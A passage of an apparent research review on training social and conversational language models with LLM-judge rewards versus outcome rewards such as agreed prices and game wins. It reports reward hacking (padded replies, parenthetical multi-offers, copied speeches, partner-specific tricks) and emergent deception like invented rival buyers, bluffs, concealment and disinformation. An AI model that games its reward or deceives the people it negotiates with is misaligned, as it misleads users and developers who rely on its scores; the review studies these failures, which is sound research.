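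The 2026 studies measure other kinds of agreement. The audit in *SocialRL* reports only correlations, which cannot reveal an inflated mean. *SocialGym* (2026) had Qwen3.8-27B score 4,588 episodes of social games on SOTOPIA's dimensions. The judge's scores agreed with the game results for 92.5 per cent of pairs of players who earned different rewards, or 81.0 per cent without the goal dimension. But the judge could read each game's result in the transcript. The agreement shows that a modern judge can recognise a winner, which is easier than recognising whether someone has been persuaded or consoled.

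### A reward that rose while the replies got worse

In *SOTOPIA-π*, people at least agreed that the trained policy had improved. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) describes a case in which people did not agree that training had helped. The task was to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations from DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short dialogues written by people.

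Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, served as both the policy and the judge. For each conversation, the policy wrote 16 replies. The judge compared each with the real human reply and gave two scores from 0 to 1, one for similarity of meaning and one for how much of the real reply's information it contained. The sum of the two scores was the reward, and GRPO trained the policy to increase it. This should have been easier than judging a negotiation, because the judge had the real reply to compare against.

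Gandhi and colleagues also trained models without a judge, by directly raising the probability the models assigned to the real replies. The table compares the results. Log-probability measures how likely the real replies were under each model, and values closer to zero are better. For the win rate, two annotators compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones without knowing which was which. A model whose replies people couldn't tell from a human's would score around 50 per cent.

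| Training | Final judge reward, out of 2 | Log-probability of real replies | Win rate against real replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge's score | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's score, reasoning before each reply | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitating real replies | not applicable | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Probability of real replies, reasoning before each reply | not applicable | −1.24 | 49.75% |

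The win rates are stronger evidence than the fall in log-probability that training on the judge made the model's replies worse. Before training, annotators preferred the model's reply in more than a third of comparisons, and after training they never did. The log-probability of any particular human reply can fall even when quality doesn't, because reinforcement learning concentrates a model on a few high-scoring replies. The two models trained without a judge learned from the same conversations and improved, so the reward was at fault. Letting the model reason first made it better at whichever objective it was trained on, even when that was the judge's score.

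The trained models raised their scores in several ways. They wrote extremely long replies, kept reaffirming details from the conversation, asked unnecessary clarifying questions, repeated recent turns word for word, and used parentheses to offer several possible replies at once. To see why the parentheses could help, suppose the seller of the chair asked $95 and the real buyer answered, "Would you take 85?" A reply that accepts the price, then adds offers of $85 and $80 in parentheses, contains everything the real buyer said. No person would talk like that, but a judge checking for completeness may give it a high score.

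Gandhi and colleagues stopped some of the simpler exploits by filtering replies more strictly, and then added a reward based on length, but the policy learned other exploits. Each fix removed one way to score well without making natural replies the easiest way left.

### What the checks on the judge had missed

Before training, the researchers tested their judges by comparing the scores of Claude Opus 4.5, a far larger model, with human annotations of 50 samples. Even after extensive work on the prompts, its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.34 for whether a reply captured the speaker's intention and 0.35 for style. The researchers left both criteria out of the reward and kept similarity of meaning and completeness, which had correlations above 0.5.

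Running Opus during training would have cost too much, so they chose Qwen, whose scores on those two criteria correlated with Opus's at above 0.5. They don't report how well Qwen's scores correlated with human ones. If Qwen's correlation with Opus and Opus's correlation with people were both exactly 0.5, Qwen's correlation with people could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Dropping intention and style also left nothing in the reward to discourage a reply that contained the right information in a form nobody would use.

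All the exploits worked less well on Opus 4.5. This suggests that a more expensive judge may be harder to exploit, but the replies shown to Opus had evolved to score well with Qwen. Training a policy against Opus would have favored replies that exploit Opus's errors instead, and this experiment was never run. Gandhi and colleagues also considered asking for all the scores in one call, but they gave each criterion its own call because this made the judge's reasoning easier to follow and debug. They don't claim that either arrangement resists gaming better.

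Later work on simulating people includes some protection against exploiting the judge. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a judge sees a real reply and a generated one and rates from 1 to 7 which seems more likely to be human. The reward stops rising at 5, on the reasoning that a reply that looks much more human than a real one has probably exploited the judge. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains a separate classifier to tell real users from simulated ones, rather than prompting a judge to assess naturalness. It uses a judge to check how many parts of a task the simulated user mentions, but describes this score as easy to hack, so it gives the judge the full list and the simulator only an abstract version of the task.

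### The same problem with signals from real users

Conversational proxies other than LLM judges also behave this way. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used the behaviour of BlenderBot's users to try to improve the chatbot, which Meta had released to the public. They trained classifiers on 3.1 million of the bot's messages to predict whether the user would reply at all, write a long reply, or react with joy. They left BlenderBot's weights unchanged and instead had it write 20 candidate replies and send the one with the highest predicted score.

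Choosing the replies that the classifier rated most likely to get any answer raised its average score from 0.957 to 0.999. Crowdworkers liked these replies no better than the originals, and the share of controversial replies rose from 17 to 24.5 per cent. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have been provoking people into answering once more. When replies were chosen as likely to get long answers, people preferred them in 43 per cent of comparisons and the originals in 31 per cent, with the rest tied, but unfriendly replies rose from 9 to 12.5 per cent. Replies chosen as likely to get joyful answers of at least five words also won more comparisons than they lost, and the rate of controversial replies halved.

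So a proxy can improve and damage conversations at the same time, and the damage depends on what the proxy measures. In the study, little optimisation was needed to produce both effects, since picking one reply in 20 is mild selection compared with reinforcement learning.

GPT-3.5, which rated these side effects, matched the researchers' answers more than 90 per cent of the time on narrow questions, such as whether a reply was off-topic. When asked which of two replies was better, it matched them only 64.5 per cent of the time, while crowdworkers did so 86 per cent of the time. This gives some support to Yu and colleagues' preference for separate, specific questions, at least for replies that nobody has optimised against the judge.

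### Can a policy improve while its score is inflated?

Defenders of judge rewards reply that training can improve a policy while inflating its score, and that a developer who wants a better policy can accept the inflation. On this view *SOTOPIA-π* is a success, because people scored its best policy higher than the original model on goal completion. The improvements in believability, relationship and social rules were all statistically significant, even though the filter did not use those dimensions. Mean human scores rose in *SOTOPIA-RL* too.

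Wang and colleagues also labelled some behaviour by hand, without using GPT-4's scores. In one scenario, one character plans to injure someone and a second character tries to prevent it. As the second character, Mistral talked the first out of the plan in one of nine runs before training, and the best trained policy did so in all nine. An inflated score cannot explain this difference, though it comes from a single scenario.

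The human ratings of the partner, GPT-3.5, are harder to interpret. Its goal score rose from 2.98 with the untrained model to 5.55 with the best policy, which suggests that the two sides were reaching agreements that suited both. But GPT-3.5's score was higher than the policy's 4.29. When GPT-4 took the policy's place, it scored 5.25 and GPT-3.5 scored 3.64. The trained policy may have learned to be accommodating, and a judge could mistake a friendly agreement for an achieved goal. Whether being accommodating counts as an improvement depends on whether the developer wanted a pleasant companion or a tough negotiator.

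The defenders' argument works as long as some of the judge's gain is real, and in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment none of it was. That experiment used a much weaker judge and trained with reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further from its starting point than one round of filtering. Its task was also to reply as a person would, so a long and helpful answer would have failed. Any of these differences could explain the worse outcome, and no study has varied them one at a time. The judge's score rose in both experiments, so a developer would have needed human ratings to know which policy to keep.

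## The case for rewards taken from outcomes

A developer can also avoid a judge's inflated scores by rewarding outcomes that don't need a judge. The transcript shows the price two characters agreed on, and the rules of a game determine which team won. The reward can also depend on what people do after a conversation, such as whether they give money to a charity. Supporters of outcome rewards want training to use such results wherever they exist, because flattery and padding then raise the reward only if they change the result.

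*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges as expensive, noisy and open to reward hacking, and proposes replacing them with win-or-lose games. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes human raters, saying they tend to reward agreeable language over sound strategy. It argues that a model trained to please such raters concedes too much, whereas one trained on profit has to learn when to hold out.

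### Agreed prices as rewards

In an earlier paper, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer on a reward computed from the final price:

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

B is the most the buyer may spend, C is the seller's cost and P is the agreed price. If B is $90 and C is $70 for the chair, the buyer's reward is (90 − 75)/(90 − 70), or 0.75, at a price of $75, and 0 at a price of $90. The reward is also 0 if there is no deal, which is the best result when the seller's cost exceeds the buyer's budget. If the buyer offers more than its budget, the negotiation stops and the reward is −1.

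The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, played the buyer, and a fixed copy of the same model played the seller. They bargained over 802 products taken from Amazon listings. On 128 other products, training raised the buyer's average reward from 0.01 to 0.77, while GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort earned 0.40. The policy first learned to open with very low offers, and for a while many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then made more moderate offers, and later lowered them again while still reaching a deal in about 90 per cent of negotiations.

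The buyer also did well against GPT-5.4 as the seller, which it had not faced in training. Liu and colleagues report a reward of 0.41, compared with 0.18 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. The 0.41 looks too high, because a buyer that closes 75 per cent of its deals and captures 41 per cent of the gap between budget and cost in those it closes should average about 0.31. That would still be clearly higher than 0.18.

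The same approach can teach skills that the reward doesn't directly measure. *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had a seller negotiate with several buyers over several products, and rewarded it only for the total profit at the end. The seller got better at steering each product to a buyer who valued it highly, and matched or beat much larger models at this.

### Social games as training grounds

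Games cover a wider range of social behaviour than negotiations over a price, and their rules still produce a result. *SocialGym* contains 22 games in five families: repeated strategic choices such as the prisoner's dilemma, economic games, bluffing games, games with hidden roles, and games about alliances. It reports a tournament among ten models in which the software computed every result from the rules.

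He and colleagues trained on three hidden-role games, in which a minority of players conceal which side they are on. In Werewolves, two werewolves hide among four villagers and kill one player each night, and the group votes to execute someone each day. In Undercover, most players share a secret word and the others have a related one. In Insider, one player knows the word everyone else is trying to guess. They used three others, Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, only for testing.

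The policy, Qwen3-4B, first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. It then trained with GRPO, playing one seat while fixed copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates and the larger Gemma-3-27B played the other side. For each update, the policy played eight games from each of 36 starting positions. All its turns in a game received the same advantage, which depended on whether its side won and on the results of the other seven games from that position. Training ran for 180 updates, or 51,840 games, without needing a judge.

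In *SOTOPIA-RL*, giving every utterance the full episode score made the policy worse. He et al. also gave every turn equal credit, but their policy improved a great deal. This may be partly because they compared each game with other attempts from the same starting position, so turns could not get high credit just because the position was easy.

| Qwen3-4B | Wins in the three training games | Wins in the three held-out games |
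|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Strategy advice written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| Imitation of winning turns | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| Imitation, then 180 updates on game results | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| Imitation, then 240 updates on game results | 85.6% | 44.7% |

The opponent in these tests was again Gemma-3-27B. Imitation training helped only in the games it covered, so the rise from 39.7 to 54.4 per cent is the best evidence that the model learned something more general from rewards based on outcomes.

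The size of that rise is less certain than it appears from the table. When He and colleagues repeated the training, the second run did just as well on the training games but won only 38.1 per cent of held-out games after 180 updates, slightly less than before reinforcement learning. Ten runs with half as many games per update averaged 45.8 per cent at the end. The 54.4 per cent comes from the main run's best checkpoint, chosen by its results on the same held-out games. A gain of about six points is more realistic, and close to the gains of four and seven points for a smaller and a larger Qwen3 model.

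The improvement was also mostly limited to one kind of game. In a wider test on 17 competitive games, the trained models' ratings rose in hidden-role games and, for two of the three model sizes, in bargaining. Their ratings did not change significantly in bluffing games, alliance games or games of repeated strategic choices.

The gains that did carry over were largely in teamwork. In the held-out games, players on the majority side cast 64 per cent of their votes against a hidden opponent, up from 47 per cent after imitation. Their win rate across all six games against Qwen3.8-27B, a model absent from training, also rose from 40.8 to 57.2 per cent.

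Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, had less success with win-or-lose rewards. Across six games, the average reward swung widely and showed little steady improvement. In Werewolf, it rose to about 0.88 and then fell to 0.38 by the end of training. They argue that a final result doesn't reliably show how good each move was, because it depends on the other players' actions as well as the policy's reasoning and persuasion. Their findings may differ from those of He and colleagues partly because average rewards during training fluctuate more than win rates over 360 fixed test games.

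Zhang and colleagues got better results in Avalon, a hidden-role game, by rewarding correct guesses about which side each player was on. This raised the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model from about 0.55 to 0.78. The game records each player's side, so the reward can be more specific than a win or a loss without a judge.

### What SocialGym's judge comparison tests

*SocialGym* compared an LLM judge's scores with its game results and found 92.5 per cent agreement across 15,501 pairs of players who had finished the same competitive game with different results. The judge agreed with the result when it gave the more successful player the higher average score. A tie counted as half an agreement, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The judge's average scores also ranked the ten models almost exactly as the tournament did, with a correlation of 0.98.

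The comparison doesn't show that a judge can infer a result that the transcript leaves unstated. The transcripts included the results, so a judge with no understanding of the play could have scored 100 per cent by finding the winner's name and giving that player more points.

Leaving out the goal scores lowered the agreement to 81.0 per cent, but even that agreement could partly reflect a halo effect, because a judge that sees who won may also rate the winner as more believable or better informed. A better test would cut each transcript off before the deciding vote or move and check whether the scores still predicted the winner. *SocialGym* reports no such test.

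### Outcomes measured in people

A simulated user's emotion score comes from another language model, though it can look like an outcome. How real people use their money is better evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation. Some had talked with Claude Opus 4.6, some with one of 18 professional canvassers, and some with a chatbot about an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence.

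The donations showed whether participants were persuaded, so no judge had to decide. But they were used to test an existing model, and training one on them would be slow. The median conversation took 10 minutes, so matching the 51,840 games that He and colleagues used would take about 8,600 hours of participants' time. A company with millions of users could collect outcomes much faster. However, when Pang and colleagues selected BlenderBot's messages by how likely they were to get an answer, controversial messages became more common.

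The result also depends on when the researchers measure it. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered the participants another chance to donate and found no detectable effect of the earlier conversation, regardless of the conversation partner. In their experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points over five to ten months. A reward based on the first donation would not reflect this kind of decline.

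### What the rules leave out

Games and prices cover only a small part of social life. *SocialGym* notes as a limitation that some interactions, such as settling a disagreement or building long-term trust, have no clear winner. Winning also does not show that a model has every social skill. Across the ten models, overall ratings correlated at 0.83 or more with tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs, but at 0.17 and 0.28 with two tests of whether a model respects privacy.

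Rules also contain judgements about what counts as success. In *SocialGym*'s bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81 per cent of the offers that gave it less than half of the tokens. Accepting left it with more tokens than refusing would have, but the game compares the players' totals, so its opponent did better. A policy trained on that result would learn to refuse deals that benefit both sides. That reward would be wrong for a developer who wanted a cooperative agent, even though the rule is objective.

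### Gaming a rule

Outcome rewards remove the judge's errors, but a policy can still exploit the other models in the conversation. In their first bargaining study, Liu and colleagues had software check the seller's replies and block any sale below cost. Without this check, the buyer could have earned a high reward by prompting the seller to make an absurd concession.

The policy from He and colleagues found a shortcut in Werewolves. In one game, a villager with the power to check identities announced that she had cleared Donald, and accused two players of targeting Shirley. The other three villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name as a result. All four then voted out a werewolf, and their side won.

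Copying earlier speeches is an effective way to coordinate votes, and the reward did not discourage it. The share of speeches that nearly duplicated an earlier one rose from 19 per cent after imitation training to 52 per cent after 120 updates, then fell to 43 per cent after 180. An LLM judge's ratings of how believable the players were fell from 6.5 to 5.5 and partly recovered. The win rate kept rising, so the judge was a useful check on the outcome reward.

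Players on the hidden side learned tricks that worked against one opponent but not another. Their win rate rose from 51.9 to 74.4 per cent against Gemma-3-27B but stayed at 37.5 per cent against Qwen3.8-27B. Yu and colleagues count a gain with only one partner as reward hacking. By that criterion, the hidden side hacked its reward even though the reward didn't use a judge.

### Good results by dishonest means

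The most serious objection is that an agent can get the desired result by lying or applying pressure. In the chair sale, inventing a rival seller would help the buyer whether a judge scored the goal or a script read the price. *EvoEmo* (2025) selected sellers for outcomes such as the final sale price, and reports that they developed manipulative tactics, such as falsely claiming that another buyer was interested. It adds that selection can find such tactics more easily than honest ones that work equally well.

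Liu and colleagues present a bluff by their trained buyer as a sign of skill. With a budget of $56, the buyer offered $30 and told the seller, "I can go no higher." It got the product for $30, and the formula rewarded it for the full saving. People may accept this as ordinary haggling, but the formula would reward a lie about a product defect in the same way.

Other experiments suggest that this is a general risk. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained buyers and sellers on their bargaining profits and found that they became stronger negotiators but less honest, though no part of the reward was for deception. When both sides trained together, sellers gained at buyers' expense and the total benefit fell. Every possible deal was worth making and the price only divided the benefit, so the fall must have come from negotiations that ended without a deal.

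*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. The models did this despite explicit instructions to stay truthful.

The advantage from lying can be small. In an analysis of 3,270 negotiations, *PieArena* (2026) found that an agent that lied one standard deviation more than its opponent captured about 1.9 percentage points more of the available value. A better reputation was associated with a share smaller by a similar amount. These are correlations, but even a small advantage matters in GRPO, which can magnify slight differences in reward. A single negotiation may also end before a bad reputation harms the liar.

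Some evidence suggests that an outcome reward need not make a model more deceptive, and that the effect depends on which outcome it favours. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model deceived in 51 per cent of cases before further training. Training with an outcome reward that favoured the business's interests produced no clear increase, though the estimates rose by up to 8 points and the paper cautions that the null results apply only to the amount of training it tried. When the researchers used the outcome reward in fine-tuning directed at honesty, the rate fell to 40 per cent.

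Training can also change the kind of deception a model uses. In He and colleagues' games, hidden players made fewer statements they knew to be false after training on game results, but they accused players they knew to be innocent more often, in 34 per cent of speeches compared with 22 per cent. The game's record could expose a false statement of fact more easily than a false suspicion. The researchers saw a similar change outside the games, in dialogues where an assistant had a reason to hide bad news. Between imitation and the end of the longer training run, outright falsehoods fell from 47 to 31 per cent of dialogues, while concealment and evasion rose from 27 to 45 per cent. The share of truthful dialogues did not change significantly.

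Developers also cannot rely on the people being persuaded to notice false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt the other side had lied or made things up. If a model rewarded for donations invented facts about a charity's work, donors would probably not penalise it.

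A developer could subtract points for dishonesty. In a simulation, code can detect some lies, such as a buyer's false claim about a budget that the software assigned. Most misleading statements are harder to detect without reading the conversation. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate their agents' honesty, and He and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label deceptive speeches, but both teams used these models only for analysis. If a developer added such ratings to the reward, the policy would again be learning to satisfy a judge.

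## Do judges agree with people about social outcomes?

Most social goals have no outcome that can be checked directly, such as an agreed price or a deciding vote, so a developer training a model on them needs a judge whose scores match people's. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge in 2023, when they built SOTOPIA. They randomly sampled 200 conversations, most between two models and some with people playing one or both characters. Several crowd workers rated each character on the seven dimensions and explained their ratings, and GPT-4 scored the same characters using the same instructions. The table shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the average human scores.

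| Dimension | Characters played by models | Characters played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Secrets | 0.22 | none |

The correlation between human and GPT-4 scores is 0.71 even on goal completion, the dimension that later work has most often used as a reward. Human scores therefore account for only about half of the variation in GPT-4's scores.

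The low correlations for secrets and social rules are harder to interpret because most characters kept their secrets and broke no rules, so the scores varied little. This is probably also why there is no correlation for human players on secrets, where their average score was 0, the top of the scale. But GPT-4 often scored characters above the range of the human ratings on these two dimensions, so it did miss some violations. Across all seven dimensions, when GPT-4 disagreed with the human average, its score was more likely to be too high than too low.

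Zhou and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is better at evaluating models than at evaluating people, because its correlation with human ratings fell on every dimension except goal completion when people played. However, their table shows that the correlation also rose for social rules. They collected only 60 conversations with human players, or at most 80 human-played characters, so only the drop for financial benefits is clearly larger than chance would produce. People also played only the hard scenarios, so the drop may come from the scenarios rather than from who was playing.

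### A weak test of agreement

Zhou and colleagues also report that more than 74 per cent of GPT-4's scores fell within one standard deviation of the human scores. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone is unique*, applied the same test to simulated negotiations between debt collectors and debtors. Five human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rated the quality of the interaction in 200 conversations, and nearly 73 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's scores fell within that range. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that a judge with a careful rubric can reliably substitute for human raters.

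A judge could do almost as well without reading the conversations. If human scores follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of them lie within one standard deviation of their mean, so a judge that always gave the mean would pass about 68 per cent of the time. The test is no stronger if it uses the standard deviation of the differences between judge and human scores, because about 68 per cent of those differences would lie within one standard deviation of their average however large they were.

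The five invented dialogues from earlier had human scores of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. A judge that always answers 5 is within 1.4 points of the human score on three of the five. The generous judge, which gave 6, 6, 8, 8 and 9, is never within 1.4 points, although its scores correlate with the human ones at 0.94. But only the generous judge could supply a reward for GRPO, because GRPO needs scores that differ.

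The test is also too coarse to support the comparisons that Yang and colleagues make with the judge's scores. Their trained agent, DebtGPT, scored 7.29 on user satisfaction, compared with 7.24 for the untrained Qwen3-32B. Part of DebtGPT's reward was a language model's rating of the debtor's experience, so its small lead could reflect what such models tend to rate highly.

### Group chat, persuasion and mediation

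In *Simple Agents, Biased Judges*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues (2026) generated open-ended chats among several characters and had people and LLM judges compare them in pairs. Their companion paper, *Style over Substance*, reports results for judges that include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash.

In *DiPS*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026) built an agent that persuades residents to leave before a wildfire arrives. In *MA2P*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion of people who do not state their beliefs and wishes clearly. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated mediation of 330 real civil disputes from China and recruited legal experts to check the judge.

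| Task | Judge | Sample | Human-human agreement | Judge-human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-party chat | Several, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 319 pairs in the main study | Kappa 0.29 | Kappa 0.11 to 0.17 |
| Evacuation persuasion | GPT-4o-mini | 90 dialogues | Over 80% | 72.2%, kappa 0.42 |
| Mediation: satisfaction | DeepSeek-V3 | 50 cases | Kappa 0.34 | Kappa 0.36 |
| Mediation: consensus | DeepSeek-V3 | 50 cases | Kappa 0.53 | Kappa 0.52 |
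| Mediation: litigation risk | DeepSeek-V3 | 50 cases | Kappa 0.61 | Kappa 0.67 |
| Complex persuasion | GPT-4o-mini | 400 pairs | None, as each pair had one rater | Weighted kappa 0.55 |
| Debt collection | DeepSeek-V3 | 200 dialogues | Kappa 0.57 | Nearly 73% within one standard deviation |

The kappa for complex persuasion is not comparable with the others because it is weighted. The judge and the human raters in *MA2P* chose between win, tie and loss, and weighted kappa counts confusing a win with a loss four times as heavily as confusing a win with a tie. For example, people might call four wins, four ties and two losses in ten comparisons, while the judge agrees on the wins and losses but calls three of the ties wins and the fourth a loss. Ordinary kappa would then be 0.39 and weighted kappa 0.72.

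This difference matters because Samanta and colleagues attribute their judges' poor agreement with people to two habits, one of which is a reluctance to call ties. In *MA2P*, too, people called ties more often than the judge did, but the weighting penalizes those disagreements only lightly. If Samanta and colleagues used ordinary kappa, some of the gap between 0.11 and 0.55 comes from the choice of statistic. In training, a judge that never calls a tie would also reward differences that people do not see.

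### A judge that was stricter than people

GPT-4's errors in SOTOPIA tended to be generous, but a judge can also be stricter than people. In *DiPS*, GPT-4o-mini and human annotators labelled whether each simulated resident had agreed to evacuate, with "yes" for explicit agreement to a workable plan, "maybe" for an uncertain or conditional outcome, and "no" for a refusal. Only "yes" counted as success. People counted 67.8 per cent of the dialogues as successes, while the judge counted 55.6 per cent. The two agreed on 72.2 per cent of the dialogues. Together, these rates imply that the judge rejected 18 of the 61 dialogues that people counted as successes and accepted 7 that they did not.

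Many of the disputed cases were conditional agreements, such as a van driver saying that he and his elderly passengers will go once the fire department sends a vehicle. The judge tended to label these "maybe", while people tended to label them "yes". Both had the same instructions to label conditional outcomes "maybe", so the judge may have been following the wording more closely than the annotators. A developer who treats human labels as correct would count these disagreements as the judge's errors.

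The judge still ranked the three persuasion methods in the same order as people did, but gave each a success rate 10 to 13 points lower. Agreement on individual dialogues varied by method, with a kappa of 0.67 for the adaptive method and only 0.22 for a plain prompted model. The researchers attribute the lower value to more borderline endings. However, the judge agreed with people on 25 of 30 dialogues for the adaptive method and 20 of 30 for the prompted model, a difference that could easily be chance.

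Agreement later rose to roughly 90 per cent with a shorter, simpler judge prompt. By then the researchers had also rewritten the simulated residents so that, for instance, the van driver would not agree without a definite transport plan. Both changes probably helped, the second by making endings clearer and so easier to label.

### Stated outcomes and private feelings

In the table, judges seem to agree with people more about outcomes that someone states in the conversation than about feelings, norms or how a group gets along. Comparing rows cannot establish this because the judge, the raters and the statistic differ between studies, so comparisons within a study are better evidence.

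SOTOPIA fits the pattern fairly well. The same judge and pool of raters agreed more about goals and money than about relationships, and least about secrets and social rules. Knowledge may be less of an exception than it looks. A transcript shows what a character has heard, but the raters also had to decide whether the information was new and important to that character, which the transcript may not reveal.

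The mediation study offers a cleaner comparison. Chen and colleagues asked three legal experts to score 50 cases on consensus, which is how far the parties converged on the main issues, and satisfaction, which is how content each party felt. A reader can find the parties' positions on the issues in the transcript, and agreement was much higher on consensus than on satisfaction, both among the experts and between the experts and the judge. Agreement was higher still on litigation risk, even though it is a forecast rather than a stated outcome. Whether the parties have settled is a strong clue to whether they will sue, so the experts and the judge may have relied on the same visible facts.

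The consensus and satisfaction scores can also move in opposite directions. When Chen and colleagues instructed every party to accommodate the others, the share of disputes in which everyone accepted the solution rose from 82 to 97 per cent. The consensus score rose from 71.0 to 75.5 out of 100, but satisfaction fell from 54.8 to 53.4. They call this surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. A developer who wanted to train a model to avoid it would have to rely on the satisfaction score, on which the judge and the experts agreed least.

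Evidence from other kinds of dialogue mostly shows the same pattern. SocialGym's judge agreed with game results 92.5 per cent of the time when the transcripts included those results, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of whether an everyday reply captured the speaker's intention correlated with people's at only 0.34. The main evidence against the pattern is the audit in *SocialRL*, where the judge's correlation with annotators was as high for changes in the relationship as for goal completion. That judge was newer than SOTOPIA's, and a wider spread of quality among the audited dialogues may have raised the correlations.

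### What human disagreement allows

When people disagree, no judge can agree with all of them. In the peace-making scenario, one annotator might give the goal an 8 after reading "it's fine, really", while another might give it a 3. A judge that answers 5 or 6 is closer to both annotators than they are to each other, but it may not have understood the conversation any better than either of them did.

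In the mediation results, DeepSeek-V3's kappa on satisfaction was 0.36 and the experts' was 0.34, but this doesn't show that the judge did as well as the experts. Chen and colleagues compared each expert with another expert, and the judge with the majority vote of all three. A majority vote contains less random error than one person's opinion, so it is easier to agree with.

The Pearson correlations that Chen and colleagues report allow a rough correction. On satisfaction, the experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.356. If the experts are interchangeable and their errors are independent, a fourth expert would correlate with the average of the other three at about 0.47. The three language models tested correlated with the majority vote at 0.30, 0.38 and 0.48, so only GPT-4o matched the hypothetical fourth expert. On consensus, the fourth expert would reach about 0.70, and the models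 reached 0.65 to 0.67. On litigation risk, the fourth expert would reach 0.72, and the models reached 0.68 to 0.72.

On the same assumptions, a judge with no error would correlate at about 0.79 with the experts' average rating for satisfaction. Human disagreement therefore lowers the best possible result, but it explains only part of the shortfall. It also doesn't explain the results for multi-party chat, where kappa was 0.29 between people and about 0.11 between people and the judges.

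The calculation treats disagreement as random error around a correct score, but satisfaction may not have a correct score. One expert may judge it by the money and another by whether the party was heard. The parties were simulated, so nobody could ask them how they felt. The model that rated satisfaction answered as the party, while the experts read the case as outsiders, which may have added to the disagreement.

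Language models can also agree with each other on a reading that people do not share. On consensus, the three models had kappas of 0.82 to 0.91 with each other but only 0.52 to 0.54 with the experts. On litigation risk, they agreed with each other (0.68 to 0.77) only slightly more than with the experts (0.67 to 0.70). The models' high agreement on consensus is therefore weak evidence that their scores are right.

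All of these figures may be too high for conversations with real people. Models played every part in all the dialogues except some of SOTOPIA's, and most of SOTOPIA's correlations were lower when people played. In *MEDAL* (2025), a framework for testing judges on chat in several languages, a judge also screens each line of the simulated user, and the model playing the user must rewrite any line that seems unnatural or out of place. This removes poor simulations, but it may also remove the abrupt or indirect remarks that judges and people interpret differently.

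### What Samanta and colleagues' tests isolate

Random disagreement between a judge and people should largely average out over thousands of training updates, but a consistent preference will not. Samanta and colleagues therefore looked for the cause of their judges' poor agreement with people and concluded that the judges respond more to the style of the lines than to how the speakers interact.

Suppose three friends are choosing where to eat. One suggests Thai food, another had it yesterday, and the third says, "Pizza, then." In a second version, the third friend calls both ideas wonderful, lists the merits of each cuisine and asks how everyone feels about the options. Many people would find the second version less natural and more like a chatbot, but a language model judge that rewards thoroughness and courtesy may rate it higher.

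Samanta and colleagues used what they call a Transplant Ablation to test how a single speaker changes the verdict on a group conversation. Judges consistently preferred conversations that contained one proprietary, assistant-style agent, so one participant can sway the score for the whole group. On its own, this doesn't show that the judges were wrong, because a more capable participant might have improved the conversation for everyone.

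Another test shuffled the order of the lines. The words stayed the same, but replies could appear before the questions they answered. The judges still preferred conversations in the style of GPT models, so this preference cannot depend on how well the speakers responded to one another. The result is more damaging if only the GPT-style conversations were shuffled, because the judges then chose an incoherent conversation over a coherent one. If both were shuffled, it shows only that style decides between two incoherent conversations.

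In *Style over Substance*, the judges did detect when a conversation drifted far from its topic, so their judgments depended partly on content. This is consistent with the shuffling result, because a judge can detect such drift from the vocabulary alone, without following who is answering whom.

These experiments tested judgments of naturalness, engagingness and overall quality in chats without a set goal, so they give no direct evidence about whether a judge can tell that a buyer reached $80. The results are more worrying for anyone who wants to reward companionship, group discussion or believable characters, because much of what the reward should measure there is how the speakers talk to each other.

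### Extra credit for length

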